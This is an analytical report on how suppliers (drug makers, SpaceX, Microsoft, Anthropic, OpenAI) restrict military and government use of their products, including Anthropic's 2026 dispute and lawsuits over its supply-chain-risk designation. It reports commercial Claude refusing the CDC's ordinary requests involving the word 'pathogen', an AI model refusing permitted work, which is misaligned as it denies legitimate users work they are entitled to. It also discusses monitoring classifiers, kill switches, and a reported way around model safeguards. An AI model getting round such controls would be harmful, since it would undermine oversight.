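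Another supplier, Clearview AI, had built its database by copying billions of photographs from websites and social media. It kept selling to police after the larger companies stopped, and in 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that American police had run almost a million searches.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft could give up police customers because they had many others. Clearview's business depended on the police, so it had a strong reason to keep selling to them. Unlike the drug makers that objected to executions, the companies that objected to police face recognition were not the police's main suppliers.

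### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite network that provides internet access through small dishes on the ground. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's forces used it to fly drones, find the enemy and aim long-range artillery. Fortune (2023) reported that they had no viable alternative.

That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX for Starlink support for an attack on Russian warships based at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused because he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. SpaceX could easily detect the planned use because Ukraine had to ask for support. Musk also didn't have to break a promise to the US military, since he had no military contract for the service at the time, according to Fortune (2023).

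Drone use was harder to restrict because Ukraine already had the Starlink dishes. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to limit Starlink's military use. She told reporters that ordinary military communications were acceptable but that SpaceX had never meant the service for offensive use. She cited reports that Ukraine controlled attack drones through Starlink as evidence of such use, according to SpaceNews, though SpaceX may well have had its own data. Shotwell would not describe the measures the company had taken, The Express Tribune reported.

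She also admitted that SpaceX had given little thought to how Ukraine might use the service. The company's standard terms, quoted in Fox Business' *SpaceX limits Ukraine’s military use of Starlink satellite business*, said Starlink was "not designed or intended" for use with weapons. That wording is closer to a disclaimer than a clear ban, and it covers defensive weapons as well as offensive ones. The company therefore drew Shotwell's distinction between communications and attacks largely after the fact.

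Musk's refusal over Sevastopol shows how much power a supplier can have when it controls its service remotely and the customer has no alternative. SpaceX could withhold support from a particular military operation without going to court.

Governments had reason not to leave that power with one company. In early June 2023 the Pentagon agreed to buy Starlink terminals from SpaceX for use in Ukraine, according to a CNBC report quoted in *SpaceX pentagon contract for Ukraine* (Palerm, 2023). Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, writes that SpaceX also provided a military version of the service, Starshield, and let the US government decide how to use it in Ukraine.

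In effect, the government kept SpaceX as a supplier under new terms. American prisons never managed this with a large drug maker. SpaceX had more to gain from the Pentagon than Pfizer had from prisons, and it objected to particular uses of Starlink rather than to working with the military. The Pentagon has not published the contract's price or scope, so it is uncertain how much control SpaceX gave up, and the company may have kept some right to refuse.

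### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rents out storage and computing power in the company's data centres. In early 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, as Fortune recounted. That May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms.

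Microsoft acknowledged in the same statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Its reviews had covered neither, so the assurance was limited.

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The storage had reportedly begun in 2022, and the system could record millions of calls a day, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

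On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft based this decision on its own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not open any of the ministry's files. The records supported parts of The Guardian's report by showing that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services, but they could not show what the stored files contained.

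Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft had no technical means of looking inside a customer's own servers or a competitor's cloud, but it had chosen not to look at content on Azure. The choice is defensible, because banks, hospitals and other governments would hesitate to store their data with a company that opened files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But it also meant that Microsoft could host mass surveillance for three years without finding out, despite having banned it.

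Microsoft could switch the services off without a judge's permission or the return of any product, but it acted too late to stop the unit from keeping the recordings. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to a later Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment.

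The seven weeks between the article and the shutdown gave Microsoft time to check the accusation, as any customer would want, but also gave the unit time to switch providers. A cloud customer can copy its files to another provider while the first is still investigating, whereas a prison that loses a supplier has to find and buy more of the drug.

Amazon and Google already had a large cloud contract, Nimbus, with the Israeli government. By May 2026 defence units had moved much of their cloud work to the two companies, according to The Decoder's summary of a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes. The defence ministry still wanted to renew its agreement with Microsoft at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale and mainly for simpler products such as desktop software. Unlike most of the drug makers, Microsoft seems to have lost real business over its refusal.

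### Who finds out

Microsoft had the power to cut off a customer, but it was not much better than Polaroid at discovering what the customer was doing. An employee of a Polaroid distributor supplied the delivery note that exposed the film sales. The Guardian relied on intelligence sources and leaked Microsoft documents. In both cases a journalist made the evidence public, and the company then confirmed it from records or people it could have consulted earlier.

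Some people at Microsoft may already have known something about how the ministry was using its systems. Globes reported that the company had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about that use. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, and several managers in its governance division reportedly left too. The official findings do not mention these departures, so it is unclear whether anyone concealed anything.

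Microsoft's remedies suggest that it sees its staff as a source of warnings. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, describes an anonymous channel for employees to report suspected misuse of its technology. The company also promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. Clearances matter because an employee who learns what a military customer is doing may not be free to tell a manager abroad.

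An anonymous channel would have been somewhat useful to Hunter and Williams, whom Polaroid fired. But it does not guarantee that the company will act, and people with evidence may still prefer to take it elsewhere. In December 2026 two advocacy groups filed a privacy complaint against Microsoft in the Netherlands. They cited whistleblower evidence that linked data in its Dutch facility to an Israeli government app used by Palestinians, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026).

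Drug makers can detect possible misuse more easily than cloud companies can. A state normally announces an execution in advance, and witnesses watch it, so a manufacturer knows when someone may be about to misuse its drug. An intelligence unit does not announce that it has begun to record a population's phone calls. Its cloud supplier may see only that a customer is renting more storage, as a growing hospital also would.

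## How AI labs restrict governments, and what they can enforce

Microsoft owned the servers that held Unit 8200's recordings but did not look at what was on them. An AI lab may be unable to look, because a military can run its own copy of a model on a network the lab cannot enter. Much of what is publicly known about this comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits over its designation as a supply-chain risk, in which both sides had to explain how the US military gets and runs Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models.

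### From the lab to a classified network

A government agency can use the same service that a lab sells to other customers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude. Commercial Claude has safeguards that check requests as they arrive and can sometimes intervene. Agencies can also use a model through a cloud company that hosts it, but the lab may then need that company's help to investigate a customer or end its access.

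The Department of War began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, in March 2025 through platforms run by Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These partners, which included Palantir, agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, much as wholesalers agreed to Pfizer's terms.

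In the table, the first two rows describe how such services usually work, and the last two follow the court record on Claude.

| Route | Who accepts the lab's terms | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own commercial service | The agency | The lab, through its safeguards | The lab |
| A cloud company's service | The cloud company, the agency or both | Depends on the lab's deal with the cloud company | The cloud company, at the lab's request |
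| A contractor's software | The contractor | The agency, and perhaps the contractor | The agency or the contractor |
| A classified military network | The contractor or the Department | The Department, and perhaps the contractor's cleared staff | The Department |

These routes can overlap, since a contractor's software may itself run on a classified network.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a new version of Claude Gov and gives it to the Department or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Department then test the model, partly by comparing its answers with people's. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the tests. Once the Department approves the model, an analyst can use it through the contractor's software. A monitoring tool gives each request a risk score but cannot block any requests, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the requests. If the analyst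 asks Claude to profile thousands of Americans from phone records that the government has bought, Anthropic will not know unless someone tells it.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform, the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

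Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in a statement on February 26, 2026. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale, and that the law had not caught up. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He supported partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and said that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence.

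Anthropic could drop its objection to autonomous weapons if models became reliable enough and the military had proper safeguards. The drug makers objected to any use of their drugs in executions, so improving the quality of pentobarbital would not have persuaded Lundbeck to supply it for that purpose.

The exceptions do not cover mass surveillance of foreigners, and they allow Claude to help choose targets if a human makes the decision. An official told Axios that both exceptions had a considerable grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate over individual uses. This complaint is reasonable, because people could disagree about whether a weapon is autonomous if an officer has five seconds to approve each target that a model suggests.

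Anthropic may have tried to deal with such cases by allowing exceptions to its own rules. Emil Michael, the Department's chief negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic denies that it ever wanted a role in approving operations and says it offered contract language giving up any veto. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic offered some flexibility, but in a form that no military would like, because a commander can plan around a fixed rule more easily than around having to call a supplier for an exception.

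### Contract terms, training and hosting

A lab can write a limit into a contract, train the model to refuse, or keep control of the computers and updates the customer depends on.

Anthropic's two exceptions were contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical way to enforce its usage policy against the Department. Anthropic could complain about a breach or stop supplying the model, but it had to learn of the breach first. During the negotiations, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it disliked the terms.

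A refusal trained into a model can block a use the lab never learns about, because the refusal is part of the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow broader principles that the company calls a constitution. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), such restrictions have more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

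In 2025, commercial Claude refused some of the CDC's requests. The Internet Governance Project says that Claude refused to handle the word "pathogen", which the CDC needs for its work on disease. It calls such controls crude because they miss the context of a request. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. It also trains Claude Gov to work with classified documents that the commercial version might refuse.

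Training a model to refuse works best when the request reveals the danger, as with a request for a nerve agent recipe. Mass surveillance is much harder to recognise, because the same request can serve foreign intelligence or domestic spying, and an analyst can split a large task into small, innocent-looking ones. A model that refused every request that might aid surveillance would be useless for the intelligence work Anthropic wants to support.

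A lab has the most power when it controls the hosting of its models. Masnick's *Dario amodei stories* recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so because the Trump administration had imposed export controls on them, which the government lifted some weeks later, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. If a lab can switch off its models quickly, a government can also order it to do so.

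Anthropic has no such control over a model on a classified network. In April 2026 it told the D.C. Circuit that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Its staff cannot log into the Department's systems to change or disable Claude, and the company cannot update the model without the Department's approval. In his declarations, Michael described ways Anthropic could still affect a model after delivery, for instance through engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that those engineers would have access only if the Department granted it, and would work under the Department's supervision. By August the government had conceded in the California case that Anthropic had no back-door access.

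Anthropic can still shape each new version of Claude before handing it over. Each version is a newly trained model that completely replaces the old one, unlike a small update to ordinary software, so Anthropic could in principle add a refusal that the previous version lacked. The Department would test the new model first, but no test can cover every possible request. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the worry about a kill switch and said the Department was still concerned because the model was unpredictable. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his majority opinion in September accepted the Department's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design".

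The Department could protect itself by keeping the model version it had already tested. Anthropic could then only withhold the next version, much as a drug maker can refuse the next shipment. The stored version would soon fall behind newer models.

To answer the charge that it might interfere with military operations, Anthropic had to show in the lawsuit that it could not enforce its own limits.

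### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. The deal covered classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract, published on February 28, and wording that the two sides added by March 2. The contract lets the Department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", a principle Anthropic had rejected. It also sets limits, most of them tied to existing law and policy.

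One clause in OpenAI's contract bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording gives a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, but the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date.

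The original wording on surveillance banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and did not clearly address Anthropic's concern about data that the government can lawfully buy. The March addition bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data. As written, this is close to Anthropic's exception, and it may be broader because it is not limited to mass surveillance. But the addition ties the ban to applicable law, and the word "intentionally" could let an agency say that it picked up Americans' data while looking for foreigners. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

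The bigger difference from Anthropic's arrangement was technical. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as drones). It runs and can update its own safety software, including classifiers that flag prohibited requests. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the Department breaks its terms.

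If these arrangements work as OpenAI describes, it could detect misuse that Anthropic would never see. But its classifiers have to infer a user's purpose from the request, and an employee who notices something wrong may not be free to tell a manager who lacks a clearance, a problem Microsoft has also had to consider. The cloud-only rule keeps the model off a drone, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send instructions over a network. OpenAI therefore depends partly on the contract's wording. Fortune reported that Amodei, whose company had just lost its own deal, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

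### A question to Palantir

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive later asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used. The official said the question implied that Anthropic might disapprove, because people had been shot in the raid. Anthropic denied this, and its spokesperson said the company had not discussed particular operations with the Department, or with partners outside routine technical conversations.

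Michael gave a version of the official's account in a court declaration that March, without naming the Anthropic executive. The judge in California noted that nothing in the record showed whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the legality or morality of using it, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had assured the Department that the company did not object. The D.C. Circuit took the matter more seriously, writing that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, apparently the same incident, had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

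The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic asked the question, but there is no evidence that it interfered with the raid. If an executive did ask, the company probably did not know how the military had used its model, which fits what it later told the courts.

Drug makers routinely ask questions like this. Pfizer asked about McKesson's sale of vecuronium to Arkansas, which prompted McKesson to ask for the drug back. Michael, by contrast, listed Anthropic's alleged question among his reasons for calling the company a supply-chain risk. If a lab can't ask a contractor about a possible breach without being treated as hostile, it loses one of its few ways to learn about breaches. The contractor also has little reason to answer, since it wants to keep the same military customer.

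### Who would object if a lab gave in?

Pension funds pressed Lundbeck and Mylan to adopt restrictions. Anthropic already had restrictions and needed reasons to keep them when the government threatened its business. Some investors supported Anthropic by joining a brief that the Freedom Economy Business Association filed on March 13, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They included Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Investor Advocates for Social Justice.

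The D.C. Circuit's opinion calls the group "Values-Led Investors", a label that would not fit most shareholders. Filing a brief also costs far less than selling a large stake, as DJE did with Mylan, and does not commit the investors to act if Anthropic changes its position.

Google and Amazon, Anthropic's largest corporate shareholders, seem unlikely to punish it for accepting the Pentagon's terms. Google and Amazon's cloud business each owned at least 10 percent of Anthropic in April 2026, but neither appears among those who filed briefs for it in the D.C. Circuit. Google sells the Pentagon a competing model, Gemini, and had agreed to lift some of its usual guardrails for that work, Axios reported. According to Masnick, Amazon told the government in June about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new models, and this led to the export controls.

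Employees were more outspoken. On March 9 more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*, reported their warning that punishing a leading American lab would harm the country's competitiveness. According to a summary by OnMSFT, they also argued that developers' technical and contractual limits help prevent misuse, and that the Pentagon had other options if it disliked Anthropic's limits. Irpan (2026), in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, stresses that everyone signed in a personal capacity, so the brief committed neither employer to anything.

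Employees had less success in changing their own companies' contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that Google and OpenAI staff, in a separate letter, urged their executives to stand together and keep refusing the Department's demands. OpenAI still signed a contract. Beadon, Moody and colleagues' *Anthropic stories* quotes a transcript, seen by CNBC, of an OpenAI staff meeting on March 3. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees that they might approve of one military operation and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that."

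AI researchers have more leverage than Hunter and Williams had at Polaroid, because rival labs compete to hire them. A source told Axios that some Anthropic engineers were uneasy about working with the Pentagon at all. Amodei would have risked losing some of them by giving up the two exceptions.

Anthropic also gets some protection from being a public-benefit corporation, which under Delaware law is meant to produce a public benefit and operate responsibly. This legal form lets its directors put the company's mission ahead of a contract worth up to $200 million. In the California case, Anthropic said that abandoning its limits "would erode the very purpose" of its founding. But the legal form does not require directors to keep these limits, and a different board could decide that arming a democracy without exceptions was a public benefit.

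Anthropic has also said that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. So it seems willing to lose revenue to enforce its restrictions, although the US government had good reason to welcome this one.

Anthropic was still a private company in April 2026, but a planned stock listing would give it a wider range of shareholders. Pension funds could buy its shares and press it to keep its limits, as they pressed the drug makers to adopt theirs. Other investors might want revenue from the military and think the limits cost too much. Either group could propose shareholder resolutions, but Anthropic could try to keep them off the ballot by arguing, as Pfizer did successfully, that how it sells its products is ordinary business.

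## How the US government answered Anthropic's refusal

States that lost access to an execution drug mostly looked for another supplier. The US government could do the same with AI models, but in 2026 it also acted against Anthropic. Officials threatened to force the company to supply Claude without limits. They then declared Anthropic a national security risk and told military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

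### Three days to agree

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic could not accept that term without dropping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The two sides kept exchanging polite emails and draft contracts while arguing their case in the press. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, gave an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on. By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said his other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate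 it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime. President Trump invoked the law in 2020 to press General Motors to build ventilators. But the law mainly sets whose orders come first, and it is less clear that the government can use it to rewrite the terms of a sale. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may turn down such an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the product. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one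 of those terms. The government could have replied that the phrase covers matters such as price and delivery.

Much would also have depended on what Hegseth demanded. Anthropic's two bans were only contract terms, so dropping them would not have required changing Claude. An order to train a new version that never refused a military request would have gone much further, because Anthropic did not make such a product. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide how far the law reaches.

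Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, though the Department of War and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. If Anthropic did not help during that time, he wrote, it would face "major civil and criminal consequences". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that the Department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

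Some agencies blocked Claude that Friday, before anyone had written down the case that it was dangerous. Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, finished a four-page memo about the risk on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal finding the next day. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it received a notice on March 4 but did not see the finding itself until March 19.

On the morning of March 4, Michael was still sending Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Semafor reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until that day, when the press published a memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and Trump. Its sources said the memo spurred officials to go ahead with the designation. But Hegseth had signed his finding the day before, and the judge in California saw no evidence that officials knew of the memo by then.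 The leak may have ended the talks without causing the designation.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

A supply-chain-risk designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the product from certain government systems and contracts. Hegseth made two, under different laws. The results in the last row are as of early December 2026.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
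|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The secretary of war | The head of an agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
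| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons | A wider range of information technology |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required in advance, except in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25; petition for rehearing |

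Under both laws, the official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congress wrote the older law because it feared attacks through a globalised computer industry. The Department's 2012 instructions attributed the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic did not resemble any of these, so the newer law, which refers to "any person", was much more useful to Hegseth.

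### Pressure through contractors

Hegseth's post on X went beyond either law. He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The California court called it a secondary boycott, meaning that the government pressed other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to issue the order, but he never withdrew it. He could have enforced it quietly by giving future contracts to companies that obeyed.

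The formal designations restricted contractors more narrowly. On March 5 the Department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future contracts with the defence industry. A contractor that kept using Claude in its work for the Department would then breach its contract. MeriTalk reported that contractors could still use Claude for other customers while the litigation continued.

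That line is hard to draw in practice. Trade associations told the court that their members did not know how to handle products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. If Claude had written part of a program that a company sold to the army, the company might have to find and replace that code.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the risks of dealing with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least ten times its $200 million military contract. The company had a strong incentive to overstate the loss, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

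No state seems to have done anything like this to a drug maker. In the execution boycott, the makers put pressure on intermediaries. Fresenius Kabi stopped shipping propofol to the wholesaler that had supplied Missouri, and Pfizer's wholesalers knew they could lose all of its medicines. Hegseth instead used intermediaries to put pressure on the producer, Anthropic.

A state had little to threaten a drug maker with. Its prisons bought only a few vials a year, so no maker had reason to fear losing sales for executions. If the state had told its hospitals and contractors to stop buying from Pfizer, its own patients would have suffered. Ohio's governor feared that his state would lose medicines. The fifteen states that opposed Alvogen's court order came closest to joint action, but they asked a court to let prisons use drugs and did not try to punish the company. The Department of War, by contrast,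 could turn to other AI suppliers, and it buys from a vast number of companies that Anthropic wants as customers.

### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic filed both of its lawsuits on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California granted a preliminary injunction, which judges normally reserve for a party that will probably win. *Anthropic vs DoW 6* reports that she delayed its effect for seven days. The injunction suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252, and restored the situation that existed before the posts. It did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from moving to another supplier by ordinary means.

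Lin gave her final judgment on August 27. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly insisted on its terms and had offered to help the Department switch to another supplier. The government argued that a company this hostile might later poison one of its models, but Lin found nothing to support inferring a risk of sabotage from Anthropic's stubbornness. She wrote that the government's reading would let the secretary use the label against any supplier he thought too arrogant or difficult to trust.

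The government's account of the danger also changed. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk that the company might alter a future version. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and its only remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic.

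Hegseth had also skipped several required steps. The Department's rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not explain which milder measures he had considered. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, as the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally requires. That chance mattered because the company could have explained at once that it had no remote access to Claude on the Department's systems.

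Her most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric. In his memo, Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The same restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work.

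Lin thought that officials' later actions made their fear of Anthropic hard to believe. Besides the email about being "very close", she pointed to the government's interest in Mythos, a new Anthropic model. News reports in April suggested that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. She also cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. That point is weaker than the others, because a military can depend on a product while distrusting its maker, and the dependence makes the distrust more worrying.

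Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and repeated that the Department could buy AI from whomever it liked.

### What "manipulate" means

The challenge to the section 4713 designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the Department obtained AI during an active military conflict. The order applied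 only until the case was decided, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. The decision depended largely on the verb "manipulate". Section 4713 applies if someone might manipulate the way a product is built or run and thereby "deny" or "disrupt" its function. On the majority's reading, if Anthropic trains Claude to refuse a task and an officer then asks for it, the training manipulates Claude's design and the refusal denies the officer a function. The Department can act before this happens because the law is about risk.

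The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" behind the training, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The wording gives this reading some support, because "maliciously" comes directly before only one of the listed acts and Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

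The majority also answered Anthropic's point that it cannot interfere with a model once the Department has installed it. It reasoned that Anthropic trains each new version, and that the Department cannot rely forever on AI systems "trapped in amber". But the Department would depend on any company that trains a model for new versions, including the one that replaces Anthropic.

The judges also rejected two other arguments from Anthropic. Anthropic complained that the Department had not tried anything milder than full exclusion. The judges replied that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude. Anthropic also objected that it had received no advance warning. The majority thought any error was harmless because the Department sent its reasons on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to change his mind on June 3.

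Katsas and Rao wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition. Both courts could be right about the two statutes.

### Why the speech claim failed in Washington

The courts do conflict on free speech. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding, yet the Department awarded it a contract in July 2025. The Department kept negotiating after Amodei called for safeguards on AI weapons in a long article in January 2026, and acted only after he refused the contract term. The judges thought Hegseth's insults were a poor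 guide to whether his decision was lawful.

Lin had looked at the same few days in February and reached the opposite conclusion. The timing can't settle the matter, because Amodei both refused the term and publicly criticised the government in his statement of February 26. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports the majority's conclusion. He threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the term, and nothing in Heck's account suggests that he asked the company to keep quiet. Michael's memo supports Lin's conclusion, because he gave Anthropic's conduct in the press as one of his reasons.

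The judges also placed the burden of proof differently. In Washington, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. In California, once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial reason, the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Lin was also judging a wider set of measures. The government could well have excluded Anthropic from military systems for the refusal alone, but it seems much less likely that a quiet refusal would have led Trump to order agencies with no military role to drop Claude within the hour.

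### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so in her view it should likewise mean an intentionally subversive and deceptive act. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, possibly because of a missing "not".

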